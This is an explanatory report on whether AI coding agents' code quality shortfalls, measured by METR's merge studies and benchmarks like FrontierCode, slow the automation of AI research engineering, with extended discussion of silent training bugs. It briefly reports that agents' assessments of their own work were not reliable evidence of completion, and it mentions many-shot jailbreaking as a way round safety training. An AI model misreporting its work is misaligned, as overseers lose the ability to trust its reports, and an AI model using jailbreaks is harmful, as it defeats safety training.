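# Whether code quality shortfalls matter for automating AI research engineering

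## What code quality shortfalls are and why research engineering may differ

AI coding agents are language models that can edit files, run programs and complete software tasks with little or no human help. Their code often passes a task's automated tests but falls short of what the software's maintainers would accept. Forecasters of AI progress care about this shortfall because AI companies now use agents for much of the programming behind their own research. If poor code holds the agents back, AI research will be automated more slowly than forecasters would expect from test scores.

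Some people expect code quality shortfalls to matter little in research, because researchers throw most of their code away. Others think the main problem is code that runs without errors but gives a wrong answer, rather than untidy code.

### How a project accepts code

Most of the evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose a change. A contributor does this by submitting a pull request, which is a set of edits with an explanation of their purpose. The project's test suite, a collection of small programs, runs the software on known inputs and compares the output with the right answer. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads the edits and either merges them into the main copy or requests changes.

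Maintainers check things that tests rarely measure, such as whether the edits follow the project's conventions or change more files than they need to. Much of this concerns maintainability, which is how easily people can understand, change and extend working code.

The best-known coding benchmarks grade code only with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. The grader checks that tests which failed before the original fix now pass and that tests which passed before still pass, but no maintainer reviews the patch. The merge gap is the difference between the share of AI code changes that pass automated tests and the share that maintainers would accept.

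### Research engineering

Research engineering is the coding work of AI research: implementing experiments, writing training and evaluation code, and building data pipelines and shared tools. It does not include choosing what to study. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and all of them described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Planning came across as vital but quick.

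Experiment code answers one research question and then mostly sits unused. One of Owen's interviewees described noticing something odd in a big model, reducing it to a very simple example, and studying that example in a Jupyter notebook (a document for running short pieces of code interactively), which nobody else may ever open.

Shared infrastructure is the long-lived code that many experiments depend on, such as training frameworks, data pipelines and evaluation harnesses (programs that test a model and score the results). A fault in this code can spread widely. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its Claude models in its own work, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, triggered by a single obscure debugging flag. Anthropic also distinguishes production code from experimental code in its statistics. It put Claude's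 share of the lines merged into production at more than 80% in May 2026, while its leadership's public estimate of 90% or more also covered scripts and experimental code.

Unlike that crash, a silent error raises no error message and fails no available test, but it makes the output wrong. For example, an evaluation script might accidentally score a model on questions from the model's training data. The script would run to the end and print a plausible number. Someone fixing a bug usually knows what the right output looks like and can write a test for it, but researchers often run an experiment because they don't know what the output should be.

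### METR's merge studies

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the most direct measurement of the merge gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. Two maintainers came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

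METR asked the maintainers to review the patches on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code, as they would in real life. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards one they would merge. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. METR concedes in a footnote that the blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might recognise a human fix that the project had already merged, or guess that the author was an AI from its habits.

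Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their patches for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

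The 68% figure comes from 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include its uncertainty. If the true figure were ten points lower or higher, there would still be an average gap of about 18 or 29 points, respectively. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which could have excluded good work. But when maintainers reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. Seeing the same issue several times did not make reviewers harsher or more lenient.

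The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Scikit-learn is the closest of the three to AI research, but its smaller gap is weak evidence that the gap would be small in research code. With one or two maintainers per project, the differences may only reflect how strict each person is. All three projects are also mature, widely used tools, much closer to shared infrastructure than to a notebook.

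METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These numbers involve some extrapolation because SWE-bench tasks span a narrow range of lengths. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference is not statistically significant when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release.

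METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises after review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* similarly notes that open-source pull requests, from which these benchmarks are built, often grow out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The reviewers in METR's study also lacked the automated checks they would usually have. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. The study covers part of a single benchmark with a single agent setup, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

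METR's *Research Update* reported a smaller, earlier study in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. They estimated that those that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had originally taken a person. These are rough guesses by people outside the projects. The changes were also far bigger than in the later study, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17.

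### Ugly code and wrong code

The merge gap combines two different problems. METR's review form offered three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's standards; breaking other code; and failure of core functionality, meaning that the patch has bugs or does not fix the issue. Only the first is about style and standards. In the other two, the software does the wrong thing and the tests did not catch it.

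The Decoder, a technology news site, fairly reported that many of the rejections came from fundamental functional errors, but the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. In the August 2025 study, most of the faults concerned quality standards, though METR read only four test-passing pull requests, a tiny sample. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one got the core functionality wrong.

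FrontierCode, a benchmark that Lu, Pan and colleagues built with open-source maintainers for the company Cognition (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026), provides a good example of code that is only ugly. One task calls for a single helper function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text. But if someone later changes where the helper sends its output, the first line will go to the new destination while the rest still go to the error stream, and the maintainer made this a reason to refuse the patch. The fault has no effect until someone edits the code, so it never matters in a notebook that nobody reopens.

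A patch to ordinary software that passes every test but fails to fix the bug is a silent error by the definition above. It raises no error, and noticing it required a reader who knew the software. Such a fault matters even if the code will be used only briefly, because the output is wrong the first time the program runs.

People who think code quality hardly matters for AI research are mostly thinking of style and standards, while those who worry about it are mostly thinking of broken functionality that passes the tests. METR's average gap of 24 points combines both problems, so it can't settle the disagreement.

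Rejection rates from live projects are even harder to interpret. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected agent fixes and found that the most common reason was lost relevance, with 17.3% inactive for a long time and a further 5.9% replaced by another pull request. Neither reason has much to do with the quality of the code. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Bavota (2026) took the more promising approach of studying what developers complain about or later repair. Bavota identified 87 types of quality issue, going well beyond functional bugs, from code changes that explicitly fix AI-written code, shared conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews. This catalogue shows how varied the problems are, but not how often each occurs or how much harm it does.

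### Whether the shortfall persists in 2026

METR's sample ends just before what many programmers consider a turning point. A commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the noticeable jump in quality came with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which the study omits. The objection is reasonable, and the evidence on later models is mixed.

Results on the FrontierCode benchmark suggest that models still fell short on code quality in mid-2026, at least on hard tasks. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the benchmark's criteria, and a solution scores zero if it has a "blocker", a fault that would stop a merge. In June 2026 Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8, then the best model on the benchmark, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The newer Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, compared with the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8,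 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

These scores need careful reading because Cognition sells a coding agent and built the benchmark to be difficult. The blockers also include plain correctness, so a low score does not necessarily mean the code is hard to maintain. The scores also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0. Snorkel AI (2026) separates correctness from code quality more cleanly in its Senior SWE-Bench, which has a "basic" solve rate for behavioural tests alone and a "tasteful" rate that also counts code quality. Claude Opus 5's 62.1% on a single try, which Snorkel AI reported in July 2026, is a basic rate, so it does not measure bloat or fit with the codebase.

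The answer may also depend on which agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in real projects and found that, on several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than agents as a group differed from humans.

The most favourable judgement comes from an AI company, Anthropic, which defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build upon. Anthropic considers the evidence clear that Claude's code works. It reports that its staff have not reached full consensus on whether others can build on that code, but that many believe it was still worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and is "roughly at parity today". The company expects Claude's code to be better than human code within the year. Anthropic repeats the parity claim in a highlighted line elsewhere on the same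 page, without mentioning the disagreement.

This is staff opinion published by the company that sells the model, but the staff work with the code every day, on the kind of codebase that matters most for this question. Their opinion also doesn't contradict FrontierCode, because Anthropic's engineers direct the agent and review its work, while the benchmark gives it one unassisted try at a problem chosen to be hard. The maintainability shortfall was probably real in 2025 and has probably shrunk a lot since, especially where people give feedback, but it probably persists on difficult work done in a single attempt. Even if the model's code were as readable as human code, that would not show how often it is wrong without any visible error.

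### The two views

METR pointed out in its 2025 *Research Update* that many software projects do not need the standards of a large, mature codebase. It also raised the possibility that documentation and tidy structure matter less to AI agents, which have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory than people. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because such standards seem generally useful as projects grow.

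One view is that most research code is so short-lived that poor maintainability matters little, and the merge gap is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI can automate research engineering. The other view is that the hard part of writing research code is avoiding silent errors, which tests miss and which corrupt the results.

Both could be true at once, so the practical question is which better predicts the research speedup, the factor by which AI raises the rate of valid research results. This is different from how much faster code gets written. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. An agent that writes an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day saves that time only if the result is right, or if someone can easily find out that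 it is wrong. Four of the eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that a person has to inspect unreliable work, which may take long enough to undo the benefit of automating the task.

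## The case that research code is too short-lived for quality to matter

The short-lifetime argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers run most experiment code a few times and then drop it.
2. Maintainability pays off only when somebody later changes or extends the code.
3. Poor maintainability therefore costs little in most experiment code.
4. If agents make the later edits, it matters even less whether a person would find the code readable.

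### Why researchers write messy code

James Betker, a machine-learning researcher, wrote *Research Code* (2024) after hearing software engineers use the phrase condescendingly. Betker accepts that research code is often messy, unreadable and hard to maintain, but attributes this to the nature of the work. People building ordinary software generally know early on what it should do and how to build it, so writing design documents and tests makes sense. Researchers don't know in advance how to reach their goal, and the goal often changes along the way. Betker therefore keeps notes on what failed and tries out one-off pieces of code directly. If something works, "you cement it in place as a beacon" and branch later attempts off it.

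Code that people branch from is not quite throwaway code, even though nobody edits the original. Whoever branches off it has to understand it well enough to change the copy, and any mistake in the original passes into every branch.

The usual advice is to write code that is good enough for its expected life. Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, divide research on language models into two modes. In "de-risk mode" the researcher wants a quick answer to an important question, so works in a notebook and skips extensive documentation and thorough code review. "Extended project mode" is for work that involves several people or a lot of computing power, where a bug can force an expensive rerun. For this work they recommend tests, code review and a properly structured codebase. Perez works in de-risk mode about 75% of the time. Many-shot jailbreaking, a method of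 getting round a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour, started this way. A notebook with about 50 lines of code showed that it was worth pursuing.

A mentor of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, commented under Hughes and Perez's post that projects in that field often stay in de-risk mode almost throughout. These are impressions from people in small AI safety teams. Engineers who maintain a company's training code would presumably report that much less of their work is in de-risk mode.

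### How long the code lasts

Public code offers a rough check on whether researchers abandon their code. For *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, Zhang (2019) downloaded 1,798 repositories (projects' code and change histories) released with AI papers. Of these, 44% had fewer than ten commits (saved sets of changes), and only 20% had received a commit in the previous 90 days. Zhang criticized this because abandoned and badly documented code is hard for others to build on.

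Even code that researchers write for others to use tends to stop being updated. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) tracked 27 tools for testing how well machine-learning models perform on difficult inputs, and 22 had gone at least 180 days without a commit.

Other counts fit the argument less well. Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues (2019), in *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software*, measured the time between a repository's first and last commits. For repositories cited in preprints, most of them in computer science and especially AI, the median was eight months. That is short, but 75% of those repositories had been active within the past year, so many would go on to last longer. The median for computational science, mainly the life sciences, was only 15 days. *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers* (2020) found that repositories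 whose front pages link to papers, about three quarters of them in machine learning, had a mean of 237 commits, compared with 63 for other repositories. Some of these are probably popular libraries that cite the methods they implement, and a few heavily edited ones can raise the mean a lot.

All these studies miss the code that researchers never publish. A notebook that someone uses for one afternoon rarely reaches GitHub, so public repositories almost certainly overstate how long typical experiment code lasts. Most experiment code is probably short-lived, but a small share of it can still receive most of the edits.

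Automated experiments show the same pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent spend two days looking for ways to train a small language model faster. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, so about 97% of the experiments produced nothing that anyone would need to maintain. According to the blogger kfchou, the agent keeps a change only if it improves a single score, and otherwise undoes it. But the changes it keeps accumulate in the code that later experiments start from, and Karpathy also told the agent that a marginal gain isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity.

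### When agents write the code and edit it

Coding agents have made throwaway code much easier to produce. In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes giving an agent a question about software and letting it write code, run it and report back. Willison was starting two or three of these projects a day and kept the results in a separate repository, without reviewing them in much detail. Willison cheerfully calls the output "slop". Language models make mistakes, but Willison thinks this matters far less here because "the code itself doesn't lie". A program that runs and does the right thing shows that the thing is possible.

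AI researchers report something similar. Willison (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to explore a new idea by building something clumsy or asking a student to run a short test. Now he asks Claude Code and gets a first answer "basically for free, in terms of human effort", though it still takes a few days of computing time. Polishing the code behind that answer would make little sense, since the answer may well end the project.

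Willison also quotes Karel D'Oosterlinck of OpenAI, who uses the company's Codex agent to add one-off experiments to unfamiliar parts of a shared codebase. Codex reads the relevant discussions, fetches colleagues' experimental branches and copies over useful changes. This supports the idea that agents can cope with code that no one has prepared for them. It also makes old experiments less disposable, because an agent can find an abandoned branch and copy part of it into someone else's work.

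The best evidence that agents can do without human-style code comes from ordinary software. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The agents produced about a million lines, and the team estimates that this took a tenth of the time manual coding would have taken. The engineers accept code that doesn't suit human taste as long as it is "correct, maintainable, and legible to future agent runs".

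That still requires maintainable code, though for a different reader. The agents copied whatever patterns they found in the codebase, including bad ones, and at first the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up. The engineers then wrote their standards into the repository and had agents regularly find and fix violations. A person can review most of those fixes in under a minute. The code still needed upkeep, but agents took over most of it. Other experiments test more directly whether agents slow down when they build on agent-written code.

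### A break-even calculation

How much the mess costs depends on how often someone edits the code. Suppose an agent saves a researcher 7.5 hours on a piece of code, but its messiness adds 10 minutes to every later edit. Since 7.5 hours is 450 minutes, the saving is gone after 45 edits. These numbers are invented, but the same sum works for any others:

break-even number of edits = time saved at the start ÷ extra time per edit

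A script that someone edits twice comes out very differently from a shared training library that people edit 300 times.

| | Experiment script | Shared training library |
|---|---|---|
| Later edits | 2 | 300 |
| Time saved at the start | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Time lost to messiness | 20 minutes | 50 hours |
| Net result | 7 hours 10 minutes saved | 42.5 hours lost |

The result for the script hardly depends on the assumed 10 minutes. If the mess added an hour to each edit, the researcher would still save 5.5 hours overall. The result for the library is more sensitive to this assumption, and the library would break even only if the mess added no more than 1.5 minutes per edit. For the 44% of repositories in Zhang's sample with fewer than ten commits, at most eight commits came after the first one. If the mess added 10 minutes to each of these, it would add no more than 80 minutes in total.

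In the calculation, messiness adds the same amount of time to every edit. In a library that time might grow, because each hurried change makes the next one harder. But the mess doesn't have to stay for all 300 edits. If the 26 minutes of extra work that METR's staff estimated for a typical pull request removed the whole problem, tidying would save more time than it took by the third edit, and the 42.5-hour loss on the library would become a saving of about 7 hours. This assumption favors the agent, since a library is much bigger than a typical pull request. Still, it shows that the short-lifetime argument can hold even if quality sometimes matters, as long as researchers notice in time which code is going to last.

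The 10 minutes are also a person's time. If an agent makes the edit while the researcher does something else, the researcher may lose almost no time, and the break-even point moves much further away.

### Prototypes that become infrastructure

The strongest objection to the argument is that researchers often don't notice in time that a hurried script is becoming a library, because nobody decides that it will. Colleagues start using it because it works, and by the time anyone thinks about its quality, several other things depend on it.

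Programmers discuss this in terms of technical debt, a metaphor for shortcuts that save time now but create extra work later, like interest on a loan. A researcher who discards the code never has to do that work. The classic account for machine learning is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, in which Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), then at Google, wrote that these systems were relatively quick and cheap to develop but difficult and expensive to maintain. One reason is that experiments are easy to add as optional branches in the main code, but the branches accumulate until nobody can test all their combinations. Sculley and colleagues cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. They also warned that data pipelines can grow one step at a time into "pipeline jungles", and that time pressure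 may turn a prototype into the production system.

Sculley's team was writing about commercial products, years before coding agents existed, but an AI company's data pipelines and training frameworks grow in much the same way. For example, Hasselbring and colleagues report that Caffe, a framework for building neural networks, began as research software and five years later had a large community of users and commercial offshoots.

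*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* is OpenAI's 2026 field report on eight projects that used coding agents on scientific software, mostly in the life sciences. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues observe that a large amount of software that scientists wrote as a prototype for one paper has become long-lived infrastructure for a whole field. They cite a study of more than 9,000 published scripts in the statistical language R, 74% of which failed the first time someone ran them in a clean environment.

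Supporters of the short-lifetime argument can reply that researchers should rewrite a prototype once it proves useful, because that is when they know the effort is worthwhile. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues called scrapping a pipeline jungle and starting again a major investment, even though it could cut later costs dramatically. Agents have since made rewriting take much less effort. In one of the field report's projects, contributors used agents to replace STAR, a widely used program for analysing RNA sequences that had more than 20,000 lines of code and no active maintainer. On a test with 10,000 yeast sequences, the new version agreed with the old one more than 99.8% of the time. In a project closer to AI research, a team moved MHCflurry, a neural-network tool for immunology, from one machine-learning framework to another, changing nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The model's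 existing weights still loaded, and its predictions matched the old ones within small tolerances.

The reply is a good one for writing code, but checking code has not become easier to the same degree. In seven of the eight projects, people concentrated on verification, and Li and colleagues describe validation as the remaining bottleneck. To get the STAR replacement beyond 90% agreement, contributors had to trace individual sequences through both programs. They could do this because the old program served as an oracle, an independent way to tell whether the new output was correct. Another team rewrote a statistics package and then had agents add new methods. The first versions gave plausible results but were defective, and the team found the faults only with additional statistical tests. The typical rewrite may go less smoothly than these projects, because contributors chose to submit them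 and a company that sells coding agents led the report.

For research code, the old prototype may be the only reference to check a rewrite against. A rewrite that matches the prototype's behavior exactly will be tidier but will contain the same mistakes.

Teams may also put the rewrite off. For *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software*, Ernst, Awon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people who work on long-lived scientific programs, and all 11 described new features taking priority over maintenance. One thought that rewriting everything would be easier than understanding the existing code. Agents should help, because a rewrite now takes much less staff time away from new results. On balance, easier rewriting greatly weakens the objection where it concerns maintainability, but does less to address the worry that the prototype was wrong in the first place.

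### What the argument takes for granted

The break-even calculation counts only the time people lose when they edit messy code. It assumes the code is correct, since a wrong answer would cancel the saving.

Willison's point that code doesn't lie works better for some questions than for others. In one project, Willison asked an agent to make a text-formatting library run in an environment that didn't support it. The agent got it to run, and a working program is good evidence that it can be done. In another, the agent compared the speed of seven such libraries and produced a chart with one clear winner. Nothing suggests the chart was wrong, but the agent would still have produced a chart if it had timed the libraries unfairly. Most AI experiments are more like the speed comparison.

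The argument also assumes that messy code doesn't hide mistakes. But two of its supporters, Hughes and Perez, note that turning a notebook into a structured codebase often catches bugs, partly because notebooks let people run pieces of code out of order. Those bugs were already there when the researcher was judging the idea. The clean-up may reveal them later if the idea seems to work, but if a bug makes a good idea seem to fail, the researcher drops the notebook and probably never finds out.

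Messy code is not always hard to check, though. A single long script can be easier to check than tidy code spread over a dozen files, because a reader can read the whole experiment from top to bottom.

Clear code is useful even if nobody ever edits it, because people read code to decide whether to trust a result. This also weakens the claim that maintainability helps only when code is later changed. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) acknowledges that one-time code releases are very common in the field, but still argues for more rigorous engineering because it would help others reproduce the results.

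Supporters accept that someone has to check the code. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers with only 30 hours for a project to let agents write all the code, but says they still need to be sure it implements the experiment they intended. It suggests asking the same model for a summary and questioning it until they are confident. This check is quick but weak, because a model that misunderstood the experiment may describe what it meant to write rather than what the code does. Li and colleagues' field report also found that agents' assessments of their own work were not reliable evidence that the work was complete.

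## The case that silent errors are the hard part of research code

Untidiness does little harm in experiment code because the code is short-lived, but a silent error misleads the researcher even if they delete the script an hour later. People who worry about silent errors also think research code is especially prone to them, because researchers have little to check its output against.

### Testing code when nobody knows the right answer

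A researcher who trains a model in a new way and gets 71.3% accuracy has no known correct answer to compare it with, so the code's most important output lacks a test oracle.

Tests can still check other parts of the program, such as whether an array has the right dimensions, whether every example in the data file reaches the model, and whether the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, which training is meant to reduce) is a finite number. But a program that trains on the wrong labels will pass all these tests if the labels have the right format.

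In ordinary programming, a mistake often produces an error message. Years before agents wrote research code, Karpathy (2019) warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that neural network training "fails silently", because the possible mistakes are mostly logical and hard to test for. For example, a researcher might mirror some images to get more training data but forget to change the labels to match. The network can still do fairly well, since it can learn to recognize mirrored images and flip its answers. Or a researcher might mean to limit the size of the gradients (the signals that determine how training adjusts the model) but limit the loss instead, so that training ignores the most unusual examples. A network with such a fault usually trains normally and ends up slightly worse than it should be.

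Another of Karpathy's examples, an off-by-one mistake, has the opposite effect and makes a model look better than it is, because the model can see what it is supposed to predict. Karpathy concluded that a "fast and furious" approach to training neural networks does not work. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the quick notebook experiments that supporters of the short-lifetime argument recommend, though Karpathy was writing about getting one network to train well, and a rough first test of an idea can tolerate more faults.

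In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) measured how much the usual quick tests miss. Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 working models, then in 191 models of other designs. A smoke test, which runs the model once to see whether it works, exposed 3% of the planted bugs in the first group and practically none in the second. Another commonly recommended test, which trains the model on one small batch to see whether it can memorize it, exposed 24% and 22%. Many of the planted bugs don't stop the loss from falling, so this test can't reveal them. Gwardys's own set of 18 checks caught 78% in both groups, but all the bugs were in the model or the training step, the parts those checks cover.

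Anyone can see whether experiment code runs, but it is harder to tell whether it carries out the experiment the researcher had in mind, because no written plan settles every detail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless classes writing experiment code, like proving a mathematical result, as a "crisp" task, where experts can verify success and agree about it, rather than a "fuzzy" one, where they may reasonably disagree. That description fits a coding competition, where an automatic checker has the right answers, better than it fits an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls.

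Critics of relying on AI-written code that nobody has understood give the example of a scoring bug that could arise in research on weak-to-strong generalization. In this research, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Researchers judge a training method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's accuracy and the best accuracy the strong model could reach.

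Suppose the weak model gets 60% and the strong model could reach 80%. After training with a new method, the strong model answers 105 of 150 questions correctly, or 70%, so the method has closed half the gap. But suppose the scoring code leaves out 10 answers that it can't read, when it should mark them wrong. The score becomes 105 out of 140, or 75%, and the method seems to have closed three quarters of the gap. The tests pass, because every question went in and a sensible percentage came out. A team that compares many methods with this code will overrate any method that produces unreadable answers, and may drop a better one. This example is invented, but the mistake is easy to make, and reading the scoring function would probably reveal it.

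### The gradient accumulation bug

A real bug that came to wide attention in 2024 was just as simple, and it was in widely used libraries for training language models.

These models learn from text in batches. A large batch may not fit in memory, so the program splits it into smaller pieces called micro-batches, computes the gradients for each, adds them up and updates the model once. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

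The loss for a batch is an average over its tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model has to predict. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. The faulty code averaged the two means:

(4.0 + 2.0) ÷ 2 = 3.0

But the second micro-batch has nine times as many tokens, so it should count for nine times as much:

(10 × 4.0 + 90 × 2.0) ÷ 100 = 2.2

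The gradients are wrong in the same way. Each token in the short micro-batch influences the model nine times as strongly as each token in the long one, although all tokens should count equally. The code runs without crashing, and a loss of 3.0 is believable.

If both micro-batches had 50 tokens, the two calculations would agree, so a test using made-up texts of equal length, the easiest kind to write, would pass. The error can also go in either direction. If the short micro-batch had a loss of 2.0 and the long one 4.0, the faulty code would still give 3.0, but the correct value would be 3.8.

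According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a researcher named Zhaofeng first found in 2021 that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered this in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes software for adapting language models, traced the gap to a division by the number of tokens, because the loss curves matched once it removed that step. A popular theory had blamed rounding errors, which build up when a computer adds many numbers, but researchers had already found the same gap when they did the additions at higher precision.

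The bug, which Unsloth described as universal, reached many libraries, but it does no harm when every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, as when a program cuts its training text into equal pieces. Unsloth also trained small add-ons to a model with different numbers of micro-batches, and found that the more micro-batches it used, the further the add-ons' weights moved from those of the full-batch version. This confirms that the bug changed the models, but doesn't show that anyone using them would have noticed.

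People found this bug because gradient accumulation is supposed to give the same result as full-batch training, and anyone can run both and compare them. Even so, three years passed between the first discovery and the wider fix. A new training method usually has no known-correct version to compare against.

Within days, Unsloth and Hugging Face corrected the training program in Hugging Face's Transformers, one of the most widely used libraries in the field. Hugging Face's current documentation page, *Gradient accumulation*, explains that the program now divides the loss by the number of predicted tokens across all the micro-batches. But researchers who write their own loss function must make it accept that number as an extra input and divide by it. Otherwise, the program divides by the number of micro-batches, as before. Custom loss functions are common in experiment code, so researchers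 trying something new are the most likely to reintroduce the error.

### Silent errors in human-written training code

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful survey. It covers 88 silent errors with known causes: 70 from GitHub issues, 16 from discussion forums and two from industrial reports.

| Where the error was | Share of the 88 errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
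| Training framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and its drivers | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

About half of the errors were in the frameworks, mathematical operations and compilers that many experiments share, so a researcher can write a correct script and still get a wrong result. About a third were in the user's own code, such as forgetting to clear the previous step's gradients or giving the optimizer (the part of the program that adjusts the model) the wrong set of weights. Some of these are poor design choices, such as an unsuitable loss function, which not everyone would call bugs.

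The true share in users' own code is probably larger. Most of the sample came from the issue trackers of popular libraries, where people report the library's faults and have little reason to report their own. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues also kept only well-documented errors that someone had diagnosed, so the sample excludes errors that nobody noticed.

Gwardys looked at a different collection, 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Six were questions rather than bugs, 13 produced an error message, and nine were silent. So about 40% of the actual bugs were silent, even though people mostly ask for help when they can see that something has gone wrong. Six of the nine silent bugs were outside the model itself. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and labels separately, so the model trained on inputs with the wrong labels. In another, it calculated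 accuracy from arrays whose shapes didn't match.

Errors in shared infrastructure can be very expensive. In 2022 the developers of BLOOM-176B, a large open language model, were training it on 384 GPUs. Some layers were copied across several GPUs, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. But a bug in the optimizer limited the size of these layers' gradients on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss still looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after 10 days, and only because they were investigating something else. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. When they merged the mismatched copies, the loss on unseen text was off by 1.1% after 2,000 training steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

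In slides about the same work, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues give another example from BloombergGPT, a language model for finance. The training program applied weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero, to every weight, including some it should have excluded.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, infers rules, such as "these copies should stay identical", from training programs that are known to work. It then checks whether the training process in a new run follows them. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Alarms based on the loss, accuracy and similar measures caught only two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed one error in which training stopped too early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps. Every step it ran was correct, and the tool doesn't track ordinary numbers like the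 step count.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looks for bugs in training that is spread over many GPUs. Its oracle is a simpler program that does the same training on a single GPU. The tool gives both programs the same starting weights and data, runs one training step, and compares the numbers at each stage. Some differences are harmless rounding, so TTrace first runs the simple program twice, with tiny random changes to the input the second time, to estimate how large the differences from rounding alone can get. Larger differences probably come from a bug.

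TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues reproduced in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training framework, and related software. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. One of the known bugs selected the wrong data for some words when the model was split across GPUs. TTrace found it in 54 seconds, while someone watching the loss would have needed about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to see a 3% difference.

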